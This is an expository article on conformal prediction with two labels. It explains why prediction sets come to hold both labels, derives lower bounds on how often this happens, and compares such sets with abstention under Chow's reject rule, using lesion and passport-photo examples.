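# Conformal prediction with two labels: why prediction sets become uninformative, and how this differs from abstaining

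## Prediction sets and abstention: the basic ideas

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers. The user picks a rate, say 90 percent, and the method builds the sets so that they contain the right answer at least that often. In selective classification, which many papers call classification with a reject option, the classifier may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. An ordinary classifier always makes a prediction, however likely it is to be wrong, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) observe in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Both methods address this problem.

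The reject option is older than conformal prediction. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 and gave an optimal rule for withholding an answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Conformal prediction grew out of work in the late 1990s by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London. The first of these papers, *Learning by Transduction* (1998), attached to each prediction a measure of the evidence for it. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version in common use today, to reduce the computation required.

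### A classifier with two labels

Suppose a binary classifier labels each photograph of a skin lesion as either benign or malignant. For each photograph, it outputs one number per label, and the two numbers add up to 1, for example 0.90 for malignant and 0.10 for benign. The usual prediction is the label with the higher number.

The numbers look like probabilities but may not be calibrated. A calibrated probability matches how often the event occurs, so nine in ten lesions rated 0.90 malignant would be malignant. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that neural networks rescale their final outputs to lie between 0 and 1, which does not ensure that the outputs match real frequencies. Conformal prediction leaves the numbers as they are and uses them to decide which labels to include in a set, with a cut-off chosen using examples with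 known answers.

With two labels, the prediction set for a lesion can contain one label, both labels or neither. A doctor can read a single label as an answer. A set with both labels is certain to contain the true one, but it rules nothing out. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) call such a set a tautology in *Classification with Reject Option*.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

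The recipe below follows Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

1. Keep some labelled lesions out of training. These n examples are the calibration set.
2. Give each of them a score: 1 minus the number the classifier assigned to the true label. A malignant lesion rated 0.90 malignant scores 0.10. A malignant lesion rated 0.17 malignant scores 0.83. High scores mark the cases where the classifier did badly.
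3. Choose the target miss rate α, the share of inputs whose set may leave out the true label. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new lesion, compute the score that each label would have if it were the true one, and put into the set every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

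Suppose the calibration set has 19 lesions, with these scores in order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.34, 0.38, 0.44, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.83

With α = 0.10 the rank is ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18, and the 18th score is 0.66. Now a new lesion arrives, rated 0.90 malignant. The label "malignant" scores 0.10 and goes in; "benign" scores 0.90 and stays out. Another lesion is rated 0.60 malignant. Here the labels score 0.40 and 0.60, both below 0.66, and the set is {benign, malignant}. Changing α changes the threshold and with it the sets:

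| Target miss rate α | Rank | Threshold | Lesion rated 0.90 malignant | Rated 0.60 malignant | Rated 0.51 malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.48 | malignant | malignant | empty |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.66 | malignant | both | both |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.83 | malignant | both | both |
| 0.04 | 20 | none | both | both | both |

In the bottom row, the threshold would be the 20th score, but the calibration set has only 19, so the method treats the threshold as infinite and includes every label. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n+1). The both-label sets in the two middle rows result from the classifier's own error rate. Three of the 19 calibration lesions have scores above 0.5, which means the classifier's top label was wrong for them, and three in 19 is a larger share than the miss rate in either row allows.

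The score can be any function of an input and a candidate label, not just one minus the probability. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score produces large, useless sets.

### Why the guarantee holds

The set contains the new lesion's true label exactly when the score for that label is no higher than the threshold. Nobody can compute this score until the diagnosis is known. The 19 calibration scores divide the number line into 20 intervals, including one below the lowest score and one above the highest. If the new lesion comes from the same source as the calibration lesions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of these intervals. Eighteen of them lie below the threshold, which is the 18th-lowest calibration score, so the chance that the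 set contains the true label is 18/20, or 90 percent.

For any n, the same argument gives a chance of ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) that the prediction set contains the true label, which is at least 1−α. The formula uses n+1 because the new example is ranked along with the n calibration examples. If no two scores tie, rounding up adds at most 1/(n+1) to the chance, which is five percentage points with 19 calibration examples and a tenth of a percentage point with 999.

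The argument does not depend on the classifier being accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case in which the scores are pure noise. The sets then contain a random selection of labels, large enough to reach the chosen coverage rate but useless. The argument does depend on the developers fixing the classifier before they look at the calibration lesions. If they had trained it on those lesions, the calibration scores would be too low, and so would the threshold.

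Conformal prediction also needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. This is a slightly weaker condition than independent draws from one fixed distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

A change of setting can break the condition. If a hospital calibrates on patients whom family doctors have referred to a specialist, and then runs the classifier on photographs that people send in from home, the new scores may run higher than the old ones and the 90 percent guarantee no longer holds. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example from weather forecasting, where neighbouring days resemble each other and the later data came from periods the model had never seen. Thresholds computed from all past scores gave intervals that contained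 the true temperature too rarely. Thresholds computed from a sliding window of recent scores did better and recovered soon after the data changed, but they had no formal guarantee, because no one could measure how far the weather had drifted.

### What the 90 percent is an average of

The guarantee is an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90 percent of people belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B meet a 90 percent target. Similarly, in a two-label problem where one lesion in ten is malignant, a system that returned {benign} for every photograph would also meet the target, but it would miss every cancer. Split conformal prediction does not have to behave this way, but its guarantee does not rule it out.

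A doctor would prefer a guarantee for each input, so that the set for this particular lesion has a 90 percent chance of containing the true label. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about how the data are distributed, unless it always returns every label. Developers can get closer to this by calibrating separately for different groups of patients, or for benign and malignant lesions. Each group then needs enough calibration examples of its own, which are hard to collect when the group is rare.

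The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. Once a hospital has drawn its 19 lesions and fixed a threshold, the long-run share of sets that contain the true label is fixed too, and it may not be 90 percent. Over repeated draws of the calibration set, this share follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For 19 examples and α = 0.10, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), so the share falls below 80 percent for about one calibration set in twelve. With 1,000 examples it typically lies between 88 and 92 percent, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many for most purposes.

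Readers often miss both points. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty. They compare this mistake to the common misreading of a 95 percent confidence interval, in which people take 95 percent to be the probability that their particular interval contains the true value. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) stresses that the guarantee also does not apply to single-label sets taken alone, because the 90 percent coverage is calculated over these sets together with the both-label sets, which always contain the true label.

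### Classifiers that may decline to answer

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines an abstaining classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f assigns a label to every input, and the selection function g gives the probability that the system answers on that input. In practice g is usually 0 or 1, so the system either answers or abstains. A common choice is to answer only when the higher of the classifier's two numbers, one for each label, reaches a cut-off t.

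Two quantities describe how such a system performs. The answer rate is the average of g over all inputs, E[g(X)]. The error among answers is

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)],

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It is simply the share of given answers that are wrong.

If the classifier must answer on all 19 calibration lesions, it makes three mistakes, a base error rate of 16 percent. With a cut-off of 0.70, it answers on 13 lesions and gets one wrong, about 8 percent. With a cut-off of 0.80, it answers on ten and still gets one wrong, so the error rate among answers rises to 10 percent. At 0.90, it answers on six and makes no mistakes. A stricter cut-off therefore usually makes the answers more reliable, but not always. Angelopoulos and Bates give this as the reason why guaranteeing the error rate among answers requires a separate procedure, not the unchanged conformal recipe.

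Prediction sets can themselves serve as a selection rule. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues accept single-label sets as answers and treat all others as abstentions. They match the two kinds of uninformative set to a distinction in the survey by Hendrickx and colleagues. A both-label set corresponds to ambiguity rejection, which is for inputs near the border between the labels, and an empty set corresponds to novelty rejection, which is for inputs unlike the training data. However, an empty set points to novelty only if the score measures how unusual the input is. With the score used above, the lesion that got an empty set was rated 0.51 malignant, almost on the border between the labels, and nothing about it was novel.

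### Two meanings of "coverage"

In conformal prediction, "coverage" is the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, while in selective classification it is the share of inputs on which the system answers. The two can move in opposite directions. A system that returned both labels for every lesion would have perfect conformal coverage, but its selective coverage would be zero if a clinic treated those sets as abstentions.

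Some papers use "coverage" within a few lines to mean both how often a prediction set contains the right label and how often a system answers at all. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares conformal and selective prediction on requests to voice assistants, where the task is to identify what the user wants. It gives 90.4 percent coverage for conformal prediction, with an average of 1.67 candidate labels per set, and 94.0 percent for selective prediction, with one label per answer and a guaranteed risk of 6.3 percent. The 3.6-point difference is meaningless because the first figure is how often the set contained the right label and the second is how often the system answered.

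To avoid confusion, "coverage" always appears with a qualifier from here on. The last column of the table applies each term to the 19 calibration lesions, with α = 0.10 and only single-label sets counted as answers.

| Term | Meaning | Usual name in the literature | 19 lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set coverage | Share of prediction sets that contain the true label | Coverage | 18 of 19 |
| Answer rate | Share of inputs on which the system answers | Coverage | 13 of 19 |
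| Error among answers | Share of given answers that are wrong | Selective risk | 1 of 13 |
| Base error rate (e) | Share of wrong labels when the classifier must always answer | Error rate, risk | 3 of 19 |

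## Theory: why an unsure model must return both labels

### The coin-flip case

Prediction sets are least useful when the input carries no information about the label. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, consider a problem in which both labels have probability 0.5 for every input. A method that meets a target miss rate α must then return both labels for at least a fraction 1−2α of inputs. It can return a single label for the rest, but that label is no better than a random guess.

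Let s be the share of inputs that get a single label. Half of those labels are wrong, so the method misses the true label on s/2 of all inputs. The target allows a miss rate of at most α, so s cannot exceed 2α. With α = 10 percent and 100 lesions, at most 20 lesions get a single label, about ten of these labels are wrong, and the other 80 lesions get {benign, malignant}. Empty sets would not help, because an empty set always misses and so adds as many expected misses as two single labels.

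Gupta and colleagues define a set's width as 1 if it contains both labels and 0 otherwise. Even with unlimited calibration data, the average width is at least 1−2α. In this problem, a confidence interval for the probability of malignancy could shrink to the single point 0.5, because it only has to contain the probability, which is a fixed number. A prediction set has to contain the label, which is random even when the probability is known exactly.

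### A floor for every two-label problem

The coin-flip argument extends to problems that mix easy and hard inputs, as most real problems do. For an input x, let m(x) be the probability of the less likely label given x, which lies between 0 (no doubt) and 0.5 (a coin flip). The best possible classifier always picks the more likely label and errs with probability m(x), so the lowest achievable error rate is e = E[m(X)], the average of m(x) over all inputs.

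1. A both-label set never misses. A single-label set on x misses with probability m(x) if it holds the more likely label, and with probability 1−m(x) if it holds the other one, so it misses at least as often as the less likely label occurs. An empty set always misses.
2. The overall miss rate is therefore at least the average of m(x) over the inputs that do not get both labels. That average equals e minus the part of e that falls on inputs with both-label sets.
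3. Since m(x) is never above 0.5, the part of e that falls on both-label sets is at most half the share of both-label sets.
4. A valid method has a miss rate of at most α. Hence α ≥ e − ½ × (share of both-label sets), which rearranges to

share of both-label sets ≥ 2(e − α).

The best classifier would be wrong on a share e of the inputs, but the target allows errors on only a share α. Returning both labels for an input reduces the expected number of errors by at most one half, so at least a share 2(e − α) of inputs must get both labels. With e = 0.5 this gives 1 − 2α, the coin-flip result. The derivation uses nothing specific to conformal prediction, so this minimum holds for any method that meets the target.

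A working classifier rarely reaches the lowest achievable error rate, but a similar bound holds for its own error rate e, provided that its single-label sets always contain its top label. If the top label is right at least half the time on the inputs that get both labels, those inputs make up at least 2(e − α) of the total. If it is right less often than that, the guaranteed minimum falls to e − α, because each both-label set could correct an error. Among the 19 calibration lesions, the classifier's top label is wrong on three, and the threshold for α = 10 percent leaves one of these errors uncorrected. The other two lesions must get both labels, which requires at least four both-label sets if the top label is right at least half the time on them. The method returned six, since the top label was right on four of those six lesions.

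The guarantee doesn't limit how many inputs can get both labels. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* gives two ways to meet a 90 percent target with two labels. In one, 80 percent of inputs get a correct single label, 10 percent get both labels and 10 percent get a wrong single label. In the other, 90 percent get both labels and 10 percent get a wrong single label. Only the first would be useful to a clinician.

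### Three regimes

Whether both-label sets appear at all depends on how α compares with e. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, worked out which sets are smallest on average for a given miss rate, supposing that the true probabilities are known. The answer is to include every label whose probability reaches a common cut-off t. With two labels the probabilities add up to 1, so everything turns on whether t is below or above 0.5:

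- If α is below e, the cut-off is below 0.5. Inputs whose less likely label still reaches t get both labels, and the rest get one. No set is empty.
- If α equals e, the cut-off can be set at 0.5 and every input gets its more likely label, just as an ordinary classifier would assign it.
- If α is above e, the cut-off is above 0.5. Inputs whose more likely label falls short of t get an empty set, and no input gets both labels.

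Sadinle and colleagues prove that empty and both-label sets cannot occur together in a two-label problem, even if each label has its own cut-off. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, an input can get both labels only if the cut-offs add up to 1 or less, and neither label only if they add up to more than 1. With three labels, the two kinds of set can occur together, as they do in one of the paper's simulated examples.

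The empty sets of the third regime, unlike the both-label sets of the first, are avoidable. They appear because the goal is to minimize average set size, and an empty set has size zero. A developer can put the more likely label into every empty set, which lowers the miss rate from α to e. Sadinle and colleagues show that with two labels, no other way of avoiding empty sets gives a smaller average size. They interpret empty regions as a sign that the labels are well separated relative to the target miss rate, so the user could choose a lower one.

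Replacing the likelier label with an empty set raises the expected number of misses by 1 − m(x), which is between a half and one. If the method's miss rate is exactly α, the share of empty sets is therefore between α − e and 2(α − e).

Published two-label results match these regimes. In *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), almost 19 percent of the conformal sets on a breast-cancer dataset were empty and none held both labels. *Set prediction example in the binary classification setting*, a tutorial for the Python library MAPIE, places the switch from empty sets to two-label sets at the point where the target coverage equals the classifier's accuracy.

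In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) studied software that checks passport photographs against 14 criteria, such as open eyes and no sunglasses, and trained a two-label classifier for each criterion. An empty or both-label set meant that the person should retake the photograph. Lowering α first reduced the retake rate, because empty sets disappeared, and then raised it, because both-label sets took their place. At α = 10 percent, the classifiers' error rate was 4.9 percent, 6.4 percent of the sets were empty and 1.0 percent contained both labels. The empty share is within the range of 5.1 to 10.2 percent derived above. Both-label sets could occur alongside empty ones because the figures pool 14 problems, each with its own cut-off and error rate.

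The point at which the set grows from one label to two can also be calculated for a single input. Conformal prediction gives each candidate label a p-value, which is the share of scores, including the candidate's own, that are at least as high as the candidate's. The set contains the labels whose p-value is above α. As *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) explains, in a two-label problem the set therefore contains both labels whenever α is below the smaller p-value. One minus the smaller p-value is the highest confidence level at which the set still contains only one label.

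For the lesion rated 0.60 malignant, the label "benign" scores 0.60. Two of the 19 calibration scores are higher, so the label's p-value is (2+1)/20, or 15 percent. This lesion gets both labels at any α below 15 percent. The lesion rated 0.90 malignant gets both only when α is below 5 percent.

### A worked example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 lesions and a classifier with perfectly calibrated probabilities. Its top label is right 98 percent of the time on 600 lesions, 80 percent of the time on 250, and 60 percent of the time on 150. The expected errors are 12, 50 and 60, or 122 in total, so the expected error rate e is 12.2 percent.

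At α = 10 percent the clinic tolerates 100 misses, so both-label sets must prevent the other 22. This takes the fewest sets in the hardest group, where each one prevents 0.4 errors on average, so 22/0.4 = 55 sets are enough. At α = 5 percent the sets must prevent 72 errors. Giving both labels to all 150 lesions in the hardest group prevents 60 of them. Preventing the remaining 12 takes another 60 sets in the middle group, at 0.2 errors each, for a total of 210. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

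| Target miss rate α | Errors to absorb | Both-label sets | Single-label sets | Empty sets | Floor, 2(e−α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 870 | 130 | 0 |
| 12.2% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 22 | 55 | 945 | 0 | 44 |
| 5% | 72 | 210 | 790 | 0 | 144 |
| 1% | 112 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 224 |

In the top row, the clinic tolerates 200 misses, 78 more than the classifier makes. Each empty set in the hardest group adds 0.6 misses on average, so 130 empty sets bring the total to 200.

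The number of both-label sets grows quickly as the target gets stricter. Avoiding one miss takes 2.5 both-label sets in the hardest group, 5 in the middle group and 50 in the easiest. Tightening the target from 5 to 1 percent therefore takes 290 more both-label sets. Once every lesion in the two harder groups has both labels, 100 lesions that the classifier gets right 98 percent of the time must get them too. The floor of 2(e−α) doesn't reflect this growth because it assumes the classifier would be wrong half the time on every lesion that gets both labels.

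The counts assume that the cut-off can split a group. In the example, all lesions in a group have the same probability, so the split would have to be random. Without randomisation, the recipe treats tied inputs alike, so it would return both labels for all 150 lesions in the hardest group at α = 10 percent, for 400 lesions at 5 percent and for all 1,000 at 1 percent. Real classifiers' scores usually vary enough to avoid this, but a model that outputs only a few distinct scores returns both labels for more inputs.

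A different floor comes from information theory. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) derived it from Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains about the label. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) states a version for any number of labels. With two labels, and with empty sets counted as size one, the version reduces to

average set size ≥ exp(H(Y|X) − h(α)).

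Here h(u) = −u ln u − (1−u) ln(1−u), and H(Y|X) is the average of h(m(x)) over inputs. If the exponent is negative, the floor is one label. For coin flips and α = 10 percent, the Fano floor on average size is 1.44, while the exact minimum is 1.8. On the 1,000 lesions, the Fano floor requires no both-label sets at α = 10 percent, about 90 at 5 percent and about 257 at 1 percent. The last figure is higher than the 224 from 2(e−α), so neither floor is always higher. Unlike 2(e−α), the Fano floor also covers problems with many labels.

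On real data, the share of sets containing both labels can be far above either floor. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports an experiment with 569 breast-tissue samples, benign or malignant, and a classifier that was right on 97.7 percent of test cases. The experiment ran 200 times, each with a fresh calibration set of about 85 samples and one new patient. At α = 2 percent, 33 of the 200 patients got both labels and one got an empty set.

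The base error rate was 2.3 percent, so 2(e−α) comes to about one patient in 200. Two things explain much of the gap. First, with 85 calibration samples the threshold is the highest of the 85 scores, which corresponds to a miss rate of 1/86, or 1.2 percent, so the method was stricter than the user had requested. Second, the errors were probably not close calls. If a classifier is confidently wrong about one malignant sample in the calibration set, the threshold has to rise to that sample's score, and every patient with a less extreme score then gets both labels. The single empty set is also consistent with this, since some of the 200 calibration sets would by chance have contained no errors and so produced a low threshold.

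The remedy proposed there is to fix the set size at one label, let the miss rate vary, and estimate its average. When no set contains both labels, the inequality becomes α ≥ e, so the average miss rate still cannot fall below the lowest achievable error rate.

### Why a different score does not help

With many labels, the choice of score makes a large difference to the sets. With two labels, the floor limits how far any score can reduce the number of both-label sets. Sadinle and colleagues showed that thresholding the true probabilities gives the smallest average set size. When no set is empty, the average size with two labels is 1 plus the share of both-label sets, so minimising one minimises the other. When the allowed error rate is below e, thresholding the true probabilities therefore gives the fewest both-label sets possible. The plain score from the recipe, 1 minus the classifier's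 number for the label, applies the same rule to estimated probabilities.

Two scores that work well with many labels show what happens when the number of labels drops to two.

#### Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction

Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026) observe in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* that users often want a single answer, and that average set size is a poor proxy for this. Their score is designed to minimize the share of sets with more than one label plus λ times the average set size. A large λ gives the plain score. When λ = 0, average set size no longer counts, and every set contains either the top label alone or every label.

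The table gives their results at a 95 percent coverage target, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Each cell gives the share of sets with more than one label, then the average number of labels per set. ImageNet contains everyday photographs, TissueMNIST contains microscope images of kidney cells, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered.

| Task | Possible labels | Plain score | λ chosen on separate data | λ = 0 |
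|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152-v2 | 1,000 | 46.6%, 2.3 | 37.0%, 2.5 | 24.9%, 249 |
| ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | 1,000 | 22.4%, 1.3 | 17.5%, 1.4 | 13.5%, 136 |
| TissueMNIST | 8 | 78.8%, 2.6 | 63.8%, 2.8 | 56.2%, 4.9 |
| MMLU | 4 | 67.5%, 2.4 | 58.7%, 2.5 | 54.4%, 2.6 |

On ImageNet with the ResNet model, the new score turned about a tenth of all prediction sets into single labels and increased the average set size by only 0.2 labels. It enlarges some sets that already had more than one label, which leaves more of the allowed error rate for inputs that can then receive a single label.

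With two labels no such exchange is possible, because an ambiguous set already contains both. This also follows from the score defined by Wang and colleagues. Let p be the probability the classifier assigns to its top label. The points (0, 0), (p, λ) and (1, 1+2λ) represent sets of zero, one and two labels. The first coordinate is the probability that the set contains the true label, and the second is the set's penalty. Each label's score is the slope of one of the two segments joining these points. The top label gets the first slope, λ/p, and the other label gets the second, (1+λ)/(1−p).

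The plain score is 1−p for the top label and p for the other. Under both scores, every top label ranks below every second label, and the scores of second labels rise with p. If λ is above zero, the scores of top labels fall with p under both, so the two scores put all labels of all inputs in the same order, apart from ties at exactly 0.5. Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so the sets are then identical at every α. If λ = 0, all top labels tie at zero. The sets are still identical when α is below e, because the threshold then lies among the second labels. When α is above e, the tie removes the empty sets.

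#### The cumulative score

The cumulative score addresses a different weakness. The plain score uses one cut-off for all inputs, so its sets tend to miss the true label too often on hard ones. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) introduced a score that ranks the labels from most to least likely and adds up their numbers until it reaches the candidate label. The score also includes a random element, which is essential with two labels.

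Without randomisation, the top label scores p and the other label scores p + (1−p), which is always 1. Every calibration example that the classifier got wrong therefore scores exactly 1. If the share of errors in the calibration set is above α, give or take rounding, the threshold falls among these examples and is also 1. No label can score higher than 1, so every input gets both labels, including a lesion rated 0.999 malignant. This is again a derivation, and it can be checked on the 19 lesions. Three of them score 1, so the threshold for α = 10 percent, which is the 18th-lowest score, is 1. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova had a similar problem with the passport photographs, where the version without randomisation degraded to both-label sets.

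The collapse happens because the score includes the candidate label's full probability. If the score leaves that probability out, the top label scores 0 and the other label scores p, which is also its plain score. For α below e, the prediction sets are then the same as those from the plain score.

Romano and colleagues instead count a random fraction of the candidate label's estimated probability. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) writes this fraction as 1−u, with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each input. With calibrated probabilities and a large calibration set, the threshold settles near 1−α, so the less likely label enters the set with probability 1 − α/m(x) whenever m(x) is above α.

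For the 1,000 lesions at α = 10 percent, the randomised cumulative score returns both labels for half of the middle group and three quarters of the hardest group, about 238 lesions in all, and empty sets for about 49 lesions in the easiest group. The plain score returns both labels for only 55 lesions, but its sets miss on 2 percent of the easiest group, 20 percent of the middle group and 25 percent of the hardest, while those of the randomised cumulative score miss on 10 percent of each. A hospital may well want this even miss rate, but it will see more both-label sets.

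Randomisation can also give the same photograph {malignant} on one run and {benign, malignant} on the next. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes this as undesirable in most practical situations, since no patient would want a diagnosis to depend on a random seed.

#### What does help

If the classifier's scores rank the inputs badly, a better model or a recalibration can bring the share of both-label sets closer to the optimum. If the inputs are ambiguous, only more informative inputs will lower e. The passport study measured the effect of less informative inputs by progressively reducing the information given to the classifiers. It applied the same conformal step to each version, calibrated separately for compliant and non-compliant photographs.

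| Information given to the classifier | False alarms without sets | Both-label sets | Set coverage for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 pass/fail checks and 7 measurements | 4.8% | 4% | 90.2% |
| The criterion's own check and the 7 measurements | 10.7% | 10% | 91.0% |
| The 7 measurements only | 40.0% | 55% | 93.6% |

Set coverage stayed at or above the 90 percent target throughout, and the loss of information appeared almost entirely as sets containing both labels. Part of the first row's advantage is specific to the dataset, in which each synthetic photograph breaks exactly one rule. When another check fails, a classifier can use that to predict that its own criterion is probably met, but this would not work on ordinary photographs with several faults.

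### Small calibration sets and separate calibration per label

If the calibration set is too small for the chosen α, every prediction set contains both labels, however easy the input is. This happened with the 19 lesions at α = 4 percent. Avoiding it requires at least 9 calibration examples at α = 10 percent, 19 at 5 percent and 99 at 1 percent.

These numbers seem harmless when the whole calibration set is used, but many developers calibrate each label separately to protect the rarer one. They find a threshold for each label using only the scores of examples with that label. In the passport study, overall set coverage was about 90 percent for every criterion, but for photographs with posterisation, an image fault that reduces smooth shades to flat patches, only 37 percent of the sets contained the label "violation". Separate calibration raised this to 89 percent. Other papers call separate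 calibration class-conditional, label-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction.

Each label now needs enough calibration examples of its own. Take a clinic with 200 calibration lesions, of which ten are malignant, and a target error rate of 5 percent for each label. A finite threshold for "malignant" requires at least 19 malignant lesions, so with only ten, "malignant" enters every set. The possible outputs are {malignant} and {benign, malignant}, and the system can never clear a patient. If one lesion in 20 is malignant, as here, the clinic would need about 380 calibration lesions to get 19 malignant ones. Even then, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, so if the classifier rated just one of these cancers 0.03 malignant, every lesion rated 0.03 or more will have "malignant" in its set.

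The passport study reached this limit with a joint guarantee over all 14 criteria. For 90 percent confidence that all 14 sets are right, the study divided the allowed 10 percent miss rate by 14, leaving about 0.7 percent for each criterion. At that rate, separate calibration needs at least 139 examples of each violation to give a finite threshold. The most common violation had between 93 and 143 in the calibration data, so the threshold was almost always infinite and every photograph went back for a retake. A single threshold for both labels, calibrated on about 820 photographs per criterion, stayed finite, but 96 percent of the photographs still went back.

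Separate calibration also adds both-label sets when data are plentiful. Sadinle and colleagues describe a problem in which 95 percent of inputs have label 1 and 5 percent have label 2. A single measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for label 1 and on 1 for label 2. The lowest achievable error rate is 4.0 percent, so an overall target of 5 percent is in the third regime and requires no both-label sets. The best classifier meets this target but recognises only 32 percent of the inputs with label 2.

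If the miss rate must be 5 percent for each label separately, label 1 enters the set for every measurement up to 0.645, and label 2 for every measurement from −0.645 upwards. Both labels enter between these two points, where 31 percent of all inputs fall. These figures are calculated from the set-up of Sadinle and colleagues, assuming unlimited calibration data. The overlap disappears only if the target for each label is looser than about 16 percent, which is the error rate of a classifier that treats the two labels evenly. With separate calibration, avoiding two-label sets therefore depends on how well the measurement separates the labels, and a low overall error rate does not prevent such sets if it is low only because one label is rare.

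## Theory: what abstaining guarantees and a both-label set does not

A doctor who gets {benign, malignant} for a lesion must settle the diagnosis some other way, just as if the classifier had declined to answer. With the plain score, conformal prediction and selective classification can leave the same lesions undecided, but they guarantee different things about the answers they do give.

### Chow's rule

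Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a fixed loss c. If the more likely label has probability p, answering with it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p is above 1 − c. This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-label version. With c = 0.2, the system answers "malignant" when the probability of malignancy is above 0.8, answers "benign" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The system only needs to know on which side of each cut-off the probability falls, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer.

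On the 1,000 lesions from the worked example, with c = 0.3, the rule abstains on the 150 hardest. The abstentions add 45 to the expected loss and errors on the other 850 lesions add 62, for a total of 107. The total would be 122 if the rule answered every case, and 132 if it also abstained on the middle group.

With two labels p is never below 0.5, so abstaining is never better than answering if c is 0.5 or more. The same limit appears in a scoring scheme for language models that *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) analyses. A right answer gains one point, abstaining gains none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, which is 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. Answering does at least as well as abstaining when the model is right with probability at least t, so the scheme is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t. The paper also considers systems that must learn from noise-free examples both what to answer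 and when to abstain. Up to t = 0.5, the option to abstain does not lower their worst-case loss. Above that, it lowers the loss by at most a factor of 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9, and by much less for some kinds of task.

Costs are often hard to state, because a missed cancer and an hour of a specialist's time have no common unit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's formulation with two that need no cost. A developer can cap the error among answers and answer as often as possible, or fix a minimum answer rate and minimise the error among answers. All three formulations lead to the same strategy, which is to choose the more likely label, answer if its error probability is below a cut-off, and randomise on inputs exactly at the cut-off. To see why a cut-off is best, suppose a system answered on a lesion with a 30 percent chance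 of error and abstained on one with a 10 percent chance. Swapping the two would lower the expected number of errors without changing the number of answers.

Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, study systems that may abstain on at most a given share of inputs. This suits a clinic whose specialists can see only so many patients. The best rule again abstains on the inputs whose probabilities are closest to 0.5. The cut-off now depends on how the probabilities are distributed, which the developer must estimate, but unlabelled inputs are enough because the abstention rate does not depend on the true labels.

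A cut-off uses only the order in which a score ranks the inputs, so, as Franc and colleagues show, any score works if it ranks inputs as their true error probabilities would. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, argues that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking. Temperature scaling, for example, is a common recalibration method that divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant. With two labels, this moves all the top probabilities towards 0.5 or all of them away from it without changing their order, so the system can reach exactly the same combinations of answer rate and error as before. A recalibration that treats the two labels differently can change the order.

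### Converting sets into abstentions and back

The plain conformal score applies the same kind of cut-off, set by the conformal threshold q. The less likely label scores p, so it enters the set when p is at most q. If α is below the base error rate, q is normally above 0.5, and an input gets a single label exactly when p is above q. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − q. For the 19 calibration lesions, the threshold at α = 10 percent was 0.66, so the prediction sets leave the same lesions undecided as a clinic that counts an abstention as 0.34 of an error. At α = 5 percent, the threshold was 0.83, and an abstention counts as 0.17 of an error. A user who picks α therefore also picks how much an abstention counts relative to an error, usually without knowing the value.

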